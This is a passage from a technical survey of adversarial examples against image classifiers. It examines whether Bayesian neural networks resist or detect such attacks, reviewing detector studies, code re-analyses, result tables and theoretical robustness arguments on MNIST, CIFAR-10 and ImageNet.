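Averaging would still help if independently trained networks made unrelated errors. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this in 2014 with twelve maxout networks trained on MNIST, each with different random starting weights, dropout masks and batches of training images. The ensemble misclassified 91.1 percent of FGSM examples computed against the whole ensemble with $\epsilon = 0.25$. A single maxout network had misclassified 89.4 percent, so averaging gave no protection.

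Examples computed against only one of the twelve networks still fooled the ensemble 87.9 percent of the time. That network can't do this by itself, because the ensemble is wrong only if the right class has an average probability of at most 0.5. Even if the attacked network gave the right class a probability of zero, the other eleven must have given it about 0.55 or less on average.

Error rates don't measure whether the networks agreed on a wrong class. If their mistakes were scattered over several digits, the average prediction would be wrong but visibly uncertain. Goodfellow and colleagues compared wrong answers between different kinds of model by making FGSM examples for a deep maxout network and giving them to a linear softmax regression. Where both models erred, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6 percent of the time. Random choice among the nine wrong digits would give 11 percent,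 but that baseline is too low because networks tend to favour certain classes. For example, when the same researchers fed pure noise to a maxout network, 45 percent of its confident answers were 5s and none were 8s.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" proposes that all these networks resemble the linear classifier learned from the same training set. That classifier learns similar weights from different samples of the data, so the harmful directions also stay similar. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't account for all the shared mistakes. Networks drawn from one posterior should agree at least as often as a deep network and a linear one do, but the experiment didn't include any.

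### A network that loses confidence when it is wrong

The same paper includes a radial basis function (RBF) network, which behaves as people hoped Bayesian networks would. It compares the input with a stored template for each class, and its output for a class falls exponentially with the squared distance from that template. The outputs don't have to add up to one, so all of them can be close to zero.

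Under FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.25$, a shallow RBF network misclassified 55.4 percent of MNIST digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2 percent, compared with 60.6 percent on clean digits. A confidence threshold between these values would reject most of the errors. The maxout network's confidence in its mistakes, by contrast, was close to 100 percent.

A linear unit responds more strongly the further an input moves in the direction of its weight vector, even into regions without training data, whereas an RBF unit responds only near its template. This difference comes from the shape of the functions and doesn't require averaging over weights. A Bayesian network built from nearly linear units can become uncertain far from the data only if the units' weight vectors point in different directions in different weight samples.

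RBF networks aren't a practical replacement. Goodfellow and colleagues note that the units aren't invariant to any significant transformation of the image and so generalise poorly. When they tried deeper versions, every model that resisted the attack also had a high error rate on its training set.

### Transfer and shared features

Attackers can use a posterior to find mistakes that networks share. In *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks*, Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2020) sampled weights for an ImageNet classifier with a form of SGLD. They built adversarial examples iteratively, using one sampled network per step, and tested them on an ordinary network of the same architecture that someone else had trained. Under a max-norm limit, 78.7 percent of the examples fooled it, compared with 47.8 percent when they replaced the posterior samples with one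 ordinary network trained for equally long.

The lower figure shows that much of a perturbation made for one network exploits weaknesses of that network alone. Using many sampled networks favours changes that work on all of them, and those changes also work on networks outside the sample. Attacking a Bayesian network's averaged prediction selects for the same kind of change, the kind least likely to make the sampled networks disagree. But Gubri and colleagues measured only misclassification, and their targets had no uncertainty estimate beyond the softmax.

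Attacks also transfer across architectures, though unevenly. Attacks on samples from four ImageNet architectures succeeded against a fifth 79 to 96 percent of the time. On CIFAR-10, the success rate was 85 to 97 percent for three of the targets but below 50 percent for two networks of the older VGG design.

Ilyas and colleagues argue that adversarial examples transfer between networks because of non-robust features, which are patterns in the data that are predictive but easily reversed. Two networks trained on similar data will probably learn many of the same features, so a perturbation that reverses them will fool both.

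Their evidence comes from the relabelled training images described earlier, in which only the perturbation matches the label. A network trained on these images with randomly chosen labels classified 63.3 percent of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 95.3 percent after normal training. Accuracy was still 43.7 percent in a harder version, where all images of a given class received the same wrong label and the visible content therefore consistently pointed to the wrong answer. They then trained five architectures on relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these images.

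If this account is right, the posterior correctly reflects the data when the sampled networks agree. Non-robust features do predict the labels, so the data support weight settings that use them, and more data of the same kind would make the networks agree more closely. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) qualifies this account, arguing that non-robust features rely on the same underlying patterns as robust ones. If so, a defender couldn't simply remove the non-robust features and keep the rest.

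How much an attack relies on shared features depends on its size. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports an experiment with five ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. The researchers attacked one network with 100 steps of PGD and measured how far each successful example moved the average prediction of the other four, as a fraction of the typical difference between clean images of the two classes. At a limit of 1/255, 64 percent of the successful examples moved the average by less than a tenth of that difference. The share fell to 40 percent at 3/255, 15 percent at 5/255 and 0.2 percent at 8/255, the usual limit for CIFAR-10.

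Very small perturbations therefore often exploit one set of weights, so averaging over several networks should defeat many of them. But at the usual limit on perturbation size, nearly every attack that succeeds on one network also affects the others. The measure does not show whether the networks move to the same wrong class or to different ones, so it doesn't determine how uncertain their average prediction becomes.

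On MNIST, Rawat and colleagues found that the uncertainty of Bayesian networks rose under adversarial perturbations much as it did under Gaussian noise. They suggested that the networks might be treating the altered digits as unlike the training data. But Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, found that confidence and uncertainty can both look normal when the output is wrong. They computed their adversarial examples on a Gaussian process classifier, whose uncertainty varies smoothly enough for an attacker to follow its gradient.

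## Early experiments on detecting adversarial inputs by uncertainty

In the linear example, a perturbation can either raise a Bayesian classifier's uncertainty or leave it unchanged, so only experiments can show what happens in trained networks. Several groups ran such experiments in 2017 and 2018. Most used MNIST and dropout, and most found that uncertainty rose under attack, although some of their own figures conflicted with this finding.

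### Average uncertainty under one-step attacks

Li and Gal trained fully connected MNIST networks with three hidden layers of 1,000 units, one in the ordinary way and three with dropout. The dropout networks differed in a training setting $\alpha$, meant to stop dropout from underestimating its uncertainty. If the $k$-th of $K$ random masks gives the correct class a probability $p_k$, the loss for one image is

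$$-\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}\Big)$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 0, this becomes the average of the masks' separate losses, as in ordinary dropout training. At $\alpha = 1$, it is the loss of the averaged prediction. If one mask gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, the loss is 1.20 as $\alpha$ approaches 0 and 0.69 at $\alpha = 1$, so a higher $\alpha$ penalises disagreement between masks less.

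The first attack was FGSM with $\epsilon$ up to 0.5. At 0.2, the ordinary network confidently mislabelled a 7 that still looked like a 7. The dropout networks were more accurate at the same $\epsilon$, especially with $\alpha = 1$, and the entropy of their predictions (averaged over ten masks) kept rising as $\epsilon$ grew. The second attack took repeated steps of 0.01 towards the class 0, starting from images of all the other digits. After 40 steps, which could change a pixel by up to 0.4, the dropout networks' predictions were still fairly uncertain. They became confident only where the image had come to look like a 0.

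Li and Gal called these results initial. They described their measure as epistemic uncertainty, but it was the entropy of the averaged prediction, which measures total uncertainty and can rise even when the dropout masks agree.

Rawat and colleagues tested four approximations on MNIST: Bayes by Backprop, Monte Carlo dropout, probabilistic backpropagation and the variational matrix Gaussian. Like Bayes by Backprop, probabilistic backpropagation gives each weight its own Gaussian, but it updates the Gaussian analytically as each training example arrives. The variational matrix Gaussian lets the weights within a layer vary together. The dropout network was convolutional and the other three were fully connected. For each network they measured total uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty and the variation ratio, which is the share of sampled networks whose prediction differs from the most common one.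 All three scores rose with $\epsilon$ for all four networks, while accuracy fell quickly. They concluded that Bayesian networks could be used to detect adversarial examples.

However, they reported no detection rates, and a rising average doesn't guarantee that a detector will work. Suppose that 70 percent of attacked images keep an entropy of 0.1 and the other 30 percent reach 2. The average rises to 0.67, but a detector with a threshold of 1 still misses 70 percent of the attacks. Their closest comparison between adversarial images and random noise used $\epsilon = 0.5$. An attacker can erase the digit at that limit, so any good classifier should be highly uncertain there.

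With probabilistic backpropagation, the uncertainty score did not reliably measure distance from the training data. It rose sharply even under tiny perturbations, whether adversarial or random, yet the method gave confident predictions for pure noise with the same pixel statistics as MNIST's digit images. Feng and colleagues later objected that the study used only a weak attack, on a data set from which many defences have failed to generalise.

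Louizos and Welling (2017), in *Multiplicative Normalizing Flows for Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, found a much less favourable result for dropout while proposing a more flexible approximation to the posterior. Each weight is still drawn from a Gaussian, but the method multiplies the means of all the weights leaving a given unit by one shared random number. These numbers come from a normalizing flow, a chain of invertible functions that turns simple random draws into draws from a more complicated distribution. The weights can therefore vary together, and their distribution can have several peaks, with little extra computation.

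They trained versions of LeNet, a small convolutional network, and attacked each with FGSM. On MNIST, dropout was more accurate under attack than the flow-based method, but its averaged predictions gave the top class a probability above 0.7 on average. Even with the remaining probability spread evenly over the other nine digits, its average entropy could be at most 1.27 nats, out of a possible 2.30. The flow-based method's accuracy dropped almost immediately to near chance, but its entropy rose almost to the maximum.

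The second behaviour is preferable for a system that can reject inputs, because the system could discard nearly all the attacked images. The comparison is slightly biased against dropout, because a network that still classifies some attacked images correctly should be confident about those. An average over all attacked images doesn't separate this justified confidence from confidence in wrong classifications.

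The advantage of the flow-based method didn't carry over to colour photographs. Louizos and Welling repeated the experiment on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, where dropout and their flow-based method both had a 16 percent error rate on clean images. Every method, including theirs, was overconfident under FGSM. They guessed that the larger number of input dimensions makes adversarial examples harder to recognise.

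Li and Gal thus disagree with Louizos and Welling about dropout on MNIST, although both groups used nominally the same attack. Their networks had different architectures, and they compared dropout with different alternatives. Dropout looks uncertain next to an ordinary network but overconfident next to one whose predictions are almost uniform. Both groups used Cleverhans, an attack library written for ordinary networks, so a double softmax may have weakened their attacks. Feng and colleagues didn't re-examine either study.

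### A detector based on dropout variance

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, went further and built a detector. Its first ingredient is the variance of the class probabilities across $T = 50$ dropout masks. If mask $t$ gives the probabilities $p_t$, with average $\bar p$, the score is

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_t \cdot p_t \;-\; \bar p \cdot \bar p$$

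which equals the variance of each class's probability, summed over the classes. It is 0 when all the masks agree. When half of them give the probabilities (0.99, 0.01) and half give (0.01, 0.99), it is 0.48.

Smith and Gal later showed how this score is related to epistemic uncertainty. Written out in full, the mutual information is

$$I = \sum_c \Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_{tc}\log p_{tc} - \bar p_c \log \bar p_c\Big)$$

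Replacing each $\log p$ in the mutual information with its first-order approximation, $p - 1$, gives squared terms and linear terms. The linear terms cancel because $\bar p_c$ is the average of the $p_{tc}$, and the squared terms equal $U(x)$. The variance is therefore a rough substitute for mutual information.

The detector's second measure, which isn't Bayesian, is how close an image lies to training images of the predicted class, based on the outputs of the last hidden layer instead of the pixels. A logistic regression combines the two measures. Feinman and colleagues trained and tested it on adversarial examples from the same attacks.

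They tested the detector on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They attacked only images that the network had classified correctly. The attacks included FGSM and two versions of the basic iterative method, one that stopped as soon as the network misclassified the image and one that ran for a fixed number of steps, chosen to go well past that point. The detector had to separate attacked images from a mixture of clean images and images with random noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbations.

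For each of these attacks, the table gives the share of images whose dropout variance increased after the attack and the AUROC of the combined detector.

| Attack | Variance rose, MNIST | Variance rose, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, MNIST | AUROC, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.2% | 74.7% | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Repeated steps, stopping at the first error | 99.2% | 83.4% | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| Repeated steps, continuing past it | 60.7% | 4.0% | 0.82 | 0.95 |

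Under FGSM, variance rose for most images, as the other MNIST studies had suggested. It rose for even more images when the repeated attack stopped at the first error, but fell for nearly all CIFAR-10 images when the attack continued past that point.

This fits the picture from the linear classifier. Just past the boundary between two classes, small differences between the masks decide how an image is classified, so the predictions disagree. Further steps move the image deep into the region of the wrong class, where almost every mask produces the same prediction. The longer attack changed the CIFAR-10 images more than four times as much on average (a Euclidean length of 2.14 instead of 0.48) and made them look safer without targeting the uncertainty.

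The combined detector still reached an AUROC of 0.95 on these images because it also measured distance from the training images of the predicted class, which was greater for 98.8 percent of them than for their originals. A detector that used dropout variance alone would have to flag low variance to catch them, and it would then miss most FGSM examples, so the defender would have to know in advance which attack to expect.

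Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested the detector and other methods later that year in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. According to Feng and colleagues, they broke it and most other detection schemes of the time. Smith and Gal describe the same results more favourably, calling the dropout method a "partial exception" among defences that otherwise failed. Both descriptions can be accurate if dropout made the attack harder without stopping it.

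### Examples made on another network

Wang, Vicol and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Distillation of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, measured how well Bayesian classifiers detect transfer attacks. Their main aim was to save storage, because sampling methods such as SGLD require keeping hundreds of copies of a network's weights. They trained a second network, a generator, to produce new weight settings that resemble the stored ones. They then compared three Bayesian classifiers on MNIST, one using dropout, one using the SGLD samples, and one using the generator. For the detection test, each had a single hidden layer of 100 units.

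They made and tested the adversarial examples in four steps:

1. Draw one weight setting from the source model and hold it fixed, which turns the source into an ordinary network.
2. Compute adversarial examples against this one network with FGSM or PGD, starting from images in the validation set, to get 6,000 examples.
3. Show each example to each of the three Bayesian classifiers, using 1,000 weight settings, and compute the variance score that Feinman and colleagues had used.
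4. Measure how well the score separates the adversarial examples from ordinary test images.

The attacker knows the architecture and has one draw from the source model, but not the whole distribution. The table gives the AUROC of each detector.

| Source of the examples | Attack | Dropout detector | SGLD detector | Generator detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | FGSM | 0.895 | 0.940 | 0.917 |
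| Dropout | PGD | 0.884 | 0.940 | 0.916 |
| SGLD | FGSM | 0.550 | 0.838 | 0.759 |
| SGLD | PGD | 0.569 | 0.850 | 0.828 |
| Generator | FGSM | 0.545 | 0.831 | 0.860 |
| Generator | PGD | 0.550 | 0.880 | 0.932 |

Monte Carlo dropout detected FGSM examples made on its own network with an AUROC of 0.895. For FGSM examples made on either of the other two models, its AUROC was about 0.55, close to the 0.5 of random guessing. If the scores of clean and attacked images follow Gaussians with equal spread, a threshold that wrongly flags 5 percent of clean images would catch about 55 percent of attacks at an AUROC of 0.895, but only about 7 percent at 0.55.

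Dropout uncertainty hardly distinguished the FGSM images from clean ones, even though the attacker took only one step, had no access to the dropout network's weights, and did not try to lower the uncertainty. The source of the examples mattered more than the strength of the attack, since PGD examples from the same sources gave almost the same figures.

A likely reason is that the first step of the procedure computes the perturbation on one dropout mask. The perturbation is partly fitted to that mask, so its effect differs under other masks and the variance rises. The high figure of 0.895 may therefore be partly due to a weak attack. A perturbation made on an SGLD network isn't fitted to any particular mask, so it probably affects most masks alike.

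The AUROC doesn't show how many of the transferred images the dropout network misclassified. Any it still classified correctly would be harmless, so a low score would be appropriate for them. The network was also very small, and switching off half of its 100 hidden units disturbs the predictions for clean images too, which makes attacked images harder to pick out. Dropout failed almost completely, but SGLD detected the examples from all three sources with an AUROC above 0.83, so the failure doesn't extend to Bayesian methods in general. Wang and colleagues called for tests on harder images such as CIFAR-10, with attacks designed to exploit the detector.

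Other transfer experiments on MNIST gave different results. Rawat and colleagues generated FGSM images on a separately trained convolutional network and tested their four Bayesian networks on them. The images reduced accuracy, but average uncertainty rose with $\epsilon$ for all four networks, including the one using dropout. The two findings don't strictly contradict each other, because this dropout network was larger and convolutional, and Rawat and colleagues plotted average uncertainty instead of measuring how well it separated attacked images from clean ones.

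Grezes (2023), in *Finite Gaussian Neurons*, ran a similar test on a network with two 64-unit layers and a distribution over all its weights. He counted an attack as successful if it changed the predicted class and the network gave the new class a probability above 0.5. FGSM images made with an ordinary network of the same design did not succeed until $\epsilon$ reached a few percent of the pixel range. At the largest distortions, many predictions were highly confident, but the network gave only 6 to 7 percent of pure-noise images a confidence above 0.5. Its uncertainty was therefore better at detecting noise than large adversarial changes, whereas Rawat and colleagues reported that the network responded similarly to both.

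### Mutual information on cats and dogs

Small grey images of digits are an easy case, so Smith and Gal wanted to know whether dropout uncertainty would still detect attacks on realistic photographs. They also argued that a detector should use mutual information, because using total uncertainty causes false alarms on natural images that are merely ambiguous.

They illustrated this by blending pairs of MNIST digits in two ways. Averaging the pixels gives two overlaid digits, which look like nothing in the training set. The second method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. Averaging the numbers for the two digits and decoding the result gives an ambiguous but plausible digit. Total uncertainty was high for both kinds of blend, but mutual information peaked clearly only for the overlaid digits.

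Smith and Gal found a weakness of dropout with the same method. They compressed MNIST to two dimensions, mapped the network's uncertainty across the plane, and found "holes", regions where the decoded images were nonsense but the predictions were confident. They suggested that attackers could exploit these holes. Combining several separately trained dropout networks filled in some of them.

For the main experiment they took ResNet-50, a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, and replaced its last layer with a dropout layer and a new output layer that distinguishes cats from dogs. Only these new layers were random, and each prediction averaged the outputs from 20 dropout masks. The attacks were FGSM, the basic iterative method, and a variant of that method with momentum, which carries over part of each step's direction into the next. The negative examples, which the detector should not flag,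 were clean test images and test images with Gaussian noise. The table gives the results for dropout, with $\epsilon$ on the 0 to 255 scale.

| Attack | $\epsilon$ | Changed the label | AUROC, total uncertainty | AUROC, mutual information | The same, successful attacks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 5 | 56% | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| FGSM | 10 | 55% | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Repeated steps | 5 | 90% | 0.07 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
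| Repeated steps | 10 | 92% | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Repeated steps with momentum | 5 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Repeated steps with momentum | 10 | 91% | 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

Smith and Gal concluded that only mutual information was useful for detection. Total uncertainty was misleading for attacks that took repeated steps, because attacked images nearly always had less of it than clean or noisy ones. Mutual information can't exceed total uncertainty, so a strong enough attack must lower mutual information too.

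The scores for FGSM were near chance even before failed attacks were removed. Smith and Gal suspected a link with the attack's low success rate, but their table gives little support for this. If failed attacks had been lowering the scores, removing them should have raised the scores, but they fell to 0.50 and 0.49. Mutual information did not detect the single-step attacks that fooled this network.

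The paper also says that dropout networks are harder to attack than ordinary ones, but in its own table every attack changed the label more often with dropout. For example, the basic iterative method at $\epsilon = 5$ succeeded 90 percent of the time with dropout and 76 percent without.

### The re-analysis of the cats and dogs experiment

Feng and colleagues found three faults in the published code. One was that it applied softmax twice. Another was that it ran batch normalisation in training mode, which could help the detector because the code evaluated clean, noisy and attacked images in separate groups.

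The third fault was that the code clipped the noisy images' pixel values to the range 0 to 1, although they ran from 0 to 255 before recentring. Almost every value ended up at one of the two extremes, which destroyed most of the picture and made the noisy images very similar. Their mutual information was very small, so the detector accepted them and rejected both clean and attacked images.

This made the detector look better than it was, because the noisy images counted as negatives. The AUROC against a mixed set of negatives is the average of the AUROCs against its parts, weighted by their sizes. If half the negatives are spoiled noisy images that all score below every attacked image, the AUROC for that half is 1. If the score can't separate attacked images from clean ones, the AUROC for the other half is 0.5, and the combined figure is 0.75. A detector that can't tell attacked images from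 clean ones could therefore reach the published values for repeated steps, 0.66 to 0.73. Feng and colleagues found that correcting the batch normalisation alone increased the distortion from the noisy images.

They then repeated the experiment with the faults corrected, using ten steps of PGD at a perturbation limit of 10/255. They replaced the AUROC with a plot of accuracy on the kept images against the share rejected, which rises if the detector works. The corrected curves were flat or falling for thresholds on both total and epistemic uncertainty. Random rejection gives a flat curve, and a falling curve means that the system rejects correctly classified images first. Mutual information had no advantage over total uncertainty.

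Forty steps of PGD fooled the detector more thoroughly, but Feng and colleagues noticed that the gradients were shrinking during the attack, a sign that the attack could be stronger. They therefore started from adversarial examples made with dropout switched off, then took 40 steps aimed at the uncertainty. This reduced accuracy to 2 percent and again fooled the detector.

The corrected runs all used repeated steps, so they give no new figures for FGSM on cats and dogs. The original one-step values of 0.53 and 0.56 came from the faulty code, and it is hard to say what they would have been without the spoiled noisy images. The fault made mutual information look better than it was, so there is little reason to expect that fixing it would have turned a near-chance result into a working detector.

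## Theoretical arguments that Bayesian networks resist attack

Some researchers have tried to prove that Bayesian networks resist adversarial attacks. Gal and Smith argue in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* that an ideal Bayesian network would be uncertain about every input it might get wrong. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) argue in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* that averaging over the posterior removes the gradient that an attacker would follow. Both arguments concern ideal networks that nobody can train, so their practical value depends on how closely real networks meet the assumptions.

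### Two conditions for an ideal network

Gal and Smith count an altered image as adversarial only if the network gives its wrong answer a probability above $1-\tau$, for some small $\tau$ such as 0.1. They also include meaningless images, far from any training data, that the network classifies with equally high confidence. Their proof is for two classes and assumes that no training image has both labels.

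The first condition is that the network assigns the correct label, with probability 1, to every training image and to every image made from one by a transformation that preserves its label, such as shifting a digit slightly. Nobody trains on this enlarged set, which may be infinite. The architecture must therefore be invariant to these transformations, so that fitting the original images is enough.

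Because the network's output is continuous, each image in the enlarged set is surrounded by a ball in which the correct class has a probability above $1-\tau$. The second condition is that the epistemic uncertainty exceeds $H(\tau)$ everywhere outside these balls, where $H(\tau)$ is the entropy of a prediction with probabilities $\tau$ and $1-\tau$. For $\tau = 0.1$, $H(\tau)$ is 0.325 nats.

The proof then takes three steps:

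1. Inside a ball, the network confidently predicts the class of the image at the centre, which is correct.
2. Outside the balls, total uncertainty is at least as large as epistemic uncertainty, so it also exceeds $H(\tau)$. With two classes, this is possible only if both probabilities lie between $\tau$ and $1-\tau$.
3. Every input therefore gets either a confident correct answer or an unconfident one, and neither counts as adversarial.

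The proof is short because the second condition, which requires the network to be uncertain wherever it isn't known to be right, nearly assumes the conclusion. Gal and Smith say they have not shown that such a network exists. They add that in some architectures and some Gaussian processes, uncertainty increases too slowly to meet the condition.

The first condition is hard to check, because nobody can list all the label-preserving transformations of real photographs. It is also unclear whether the list should include tiny pixel changes that people don't notice. If it does, the first condition already assumes robustness to them; otherwise, protection against them depends entirely on the second condition.

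Gal and Smith show why both conditions matter with a data set of two concentric spheres, in which a point's class is the sphere it lies on. A network with rotation invariance built in needs only one training point from each sphere to classify every other point on them, but if it is non-Bayesian, it may still be confident about points far from both spheres. A Bayesian network without the invariance would have no adversarial examples, but only because it would be uncertain about nearly every point on the spheres outside its training set.

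### HMC on digits of known density

To test the second condition, Gal and Smith needed images whose probability they could calculate. They trained an autoencoder that compresses each MNIST digit to two numbers, kept the digits 0, 1 and 4, and centered a small Gaussian on each compressed digit. Together, these Gaussians define a known probability density. They drew 5,000 points from it and decoded them into training images.

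As attacks on an ordinary network made these images adversarial, their density fell, even while the digits still looked normal. The epistemic uncertainty of an HMC network was high where the density was low. In this small setting, then, the attacks moved the images away from the data, and the uncertainty computed from good posterior samples reflected that shift.

They next attacked both networks with the momentum version of the basic iterative method. With three classes, entropy can be at most 1.10 nats.

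| Limit | Network | Labels changed by the attack | Labels changed by random noise | Average entropy after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | HMC | 14% | 10% | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | Ordinary | 52% | 3% | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | HMC | 32% | 23% | 0.59 |
| 0.2 | Ordinary | 97% | 3% | 0.03 |

At the larger perturbation limit, the ordinary network gave wrong labels with nearly full confidence, while the HMC network made fewer errors and had much lower confidence. Two details weaken the comparison. The attacker computed each gradient from a single new draw of the weights, which makes the attack noisy against an average of many networks. The HMC network was also more fragile to plain noise, which changed its labels several times as often as the ordinary network's.

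On real MNIST digits, dropout did much worse than HMC, which stayed uncertain in the "holes" where dropout is confident about nonsense images. Gal and Smith used these holes for an attack that needs no gradients. They laid a grid over the two-dimensional map, picked the points furthest from the training data at which dropout was confident, and decoded them into images. Of the resulting nonsense images, 76 percent got a probability above 0.9, compared with 60 percent for nonsense images made with a one-step gradient attack, though they generated only 15 images. On photographs of cats and dogs, averaging five separately trained dropout networks raised a detector's AUROC from 0.63 to 0.77. Gal and Smith concluded that the main obstacle in practice is poor approximate inference, which doesn't raise uncertainty fast enough away from the data.

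### Adversarial spheres in 500 dimensions

Bekasov and Murray (2018), in *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres*, used the concentric spheres to compare inference methods. They trained a logistic regression on the squares of the 500 coordinates, using 1,000 points. This model is simple enough for accurate sampling and can represent the true boundary. The attacker could choose any point on a sphere, however far from the original, and searched for the one where the model assigned the highest probability to the wrong class.

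The table includes an ensemble built with the bootstrap, which trains each member on a random resample of the training points. The accurate sampler was slice sampling, which, like HMC, draws from the true posterior if it runs long enough. The last column gives the results for a second ensemble, which Bekasov and Murray built in the same way and tested on the adversarial points found for the first.

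| Method | Average probability of the right class, ordinary points | Highest probability of the wrong class | The same points, new ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weight setting | 1.000 | 0.999 | – |
| Laplace approximation | 0.501 | 0.499 | – |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.957 |
| Accurate sampling | 0.976 | 0.558 | 0.205 |
| Variational inference | 0.991 | 0.606 | 0.516 |
| Variational inference, more flexible | 0.978 | 0.678 | 0.561 |
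| Accurate sampling, symmetric prior | 1.000 | 0.341 | 0.301 |

With accurate sampling, the worst point was still misclassified, but only by a narrow margin, and a detector could have rejected it. A fresh set of samples classified it correctly, so the attack had partly exploited the original 1,000 samples. The bootstrap ensemble stayed confidently wrong even after retraining. The Laplace approximation avoided confident errors only because it was uncertain about every point, including ordinary ones.

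Variational inference did nearly as well as sampling, even though its approximation left out the large weights typical of the true posterior. A more flexible version matched the shape of the posterior better but did worse under attack, so a closer fit doesn't guarantee better uncertainty at the points an attacker chooses.

Changing the prior produced the largest improvement. Because the true boundary treats all the coordinates alike, Bekasov and Murray gave the weights a shared mean that the model could learn. The attack then found no misclassified points, and the model was fully confident on ordinary points. This supports Gal and Smith's first condition, but choosing the prior required knowing the problem's symmetry in advance, and nobody has that knowledge for photographs.

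The attack may have been weaker against some methods than others. Because of instability, Bekasov and Murray used steps a hundred times smaller against the sampled models than against most of the others, and they stopped after ten steps without a noticeable improvement. The worst points for accurate sampling could therefore be worse than the table shows.

### Gradients that cancel on average

Carbone and colleagues started from the gradient instead of the uncertainty. They treat the inputs that can occur in the data as a smooth surface inside the much larger space of all possible inputs. They assume an extremely wide network, unlimited training data, the exact posterior and a flat prior. The argument has three steps:

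1. Each network in the posterior has zero loss everywhere on the surface. The loss therefore doesn't change along the surface, and any gradient must point straight off it.
2. The training data never leave the surface, so they say nothing about how the output should change off it. For any network with a given off-surface gradient, some other weight setting produces the same outputs on the surface and exactly the opposite off-surface gradient.
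3. The two networks fit the data equally well and have the same prior probability, so their gradients cancel in the average.

A two-pixel example shows the cancellation. Suppose the pixels are equally bright in every training image, the output is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and fitting the training data requires $w_1 + w_2 = 2$. The weights $(3, -1)$ and $(-1, 3)$ both fit perfectly, and both networks output 1 for the image $(0.5, 0.5)$. If an attacker darkens the first pixel by 0.2 and brightens the second by 0.2, the first network's output falls to 0.2 and the second's rises to 1.8. Each network is easy to manipulate, but their average is still 1. The changes would not cancel if the prior favoured one pixel over the other.

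The third step has a gap. Even if every network has an opposite partner, the posterior must also give the two groups of networks equal weight. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, describe the earlier result as a conjecture on this point and prove it for a narrower case, with independent Gaussian priors on the weights and a flat data surface that passes through the origin.

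Their proof uses the fact that an infinitely wide Bayesian network is a Gaussian process. Its average output at $x$ is a weighted sum over the training points $x_n$,

$$\bar f(x) = \sum_n \alpha_n K(x, x_n)$$

where the kernel $K$ measures the similarity of two inputs. For a fully connected network, $K$ depends on the inputs only through the products $x \cdot x$, $x \cdot x_n$ and $x_n \cdot x_n$. Now move $x$ a distance $h$ off the surface, in a direction $v$ of length 1 at right angles to it. Both $v \cdot x$ and $v \cdot x_n$ are zero, so

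$$(x + hv)\cdot x_n = x \cdot x_n, \qquad (x + hv)\cdot(x+hv) = x \cdot x + h^2$$

Only a term in $h^2$ changes, and its slope at $h = 0$ is zero, so the average output has no off-surface gradient. This holds for any number of training points, but with limited data the gradient along the surface may not be zero, and an attacker can still follow it.

Bortolussi and colleagues tested the result on a regression problem whose data lie on the line $x_1 = x_2$. With 512 hidden units, the average slope off the line was 0.013 for HMC and 0.123 for ordinary training. With 16 units, the averages were 0.056 and 0.434. Slopes along the line were between 1.1 and 1.6 in all four cases. Off-line slopes were clearly smaller under HMC, although wider networks also had smaller ones under ordinary training. As the theory predicts, the slopes of the individual HMC networks did not vanish.

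### What a zero average gradient leaves open

A zero gradient means only that the prediction is flat at one point. Let $t$ be the distance that an attacker moves an image off the data surface, and suppose that two equally probable networks give the correct class the logits

$$z_A = 2 + 10t - 200t^2, \qquad z_B = 2 - 10t - 200t^2$$

At $t = 0$ the two networks' slopes are $+10$ and $-10$, so the average gradient is zero and FGSM doesn't move the image in this direction. The correct class has a probability of 0.88 there. At $t = 0.15$ the logits are −1 and −4, so both networks agree on the wrong class, and the average probability of the correct class is 0.14.

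An attacker could find this point by trying a few distances at random, or even by using gradients. At $t = 0.05$ the two networks' slopes are −10 and −30, so following either gradient moves the attacker further out. The standard form of PGD starts with a random step, which moves it away from the one place where the gradients cancel.

How far this can happen depends on the kernel. With the common squared-exponential kernel and a flat surface, moving straight off the surface multiplies the average output by a factor between 0 and 1. The prediction then becomes less certain without changing class, as people hoped. The theorem alone doesn't guarantee this, and real images don't lie on a flat surface. The cancellation also doesn't affect directions that the training data determine, and changes along those directions were enough to fool the 784-feature classifier.

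A very small gradient isn't a defence either, because FGSM uses only its sign. Both papers acknowledge this. They also report that the average gradient on MNIST and FashionMNIST images shrank as the number of posterior samples grew, but it would shrink even if the gradients didn't fully cancel. For example, if a pixel's gradient has a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.1 across networks, averaging 100 networks reduces its typical size from 0.1 to 0.014, yet FGSM still gets the right sign 84 percent of the time.

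### The MNIST results and the re-run

Carbone and colleagues tested the prediction on 500 images with 250 posterior samples and a perturbation limit of 0.1, and accuracy barely fell under attack. Feng and colleagues repeated the MNIST attacks after removing the second softmax, rescaling the oversized logits and attacking the averaged prediction instead of averaging the gradients.

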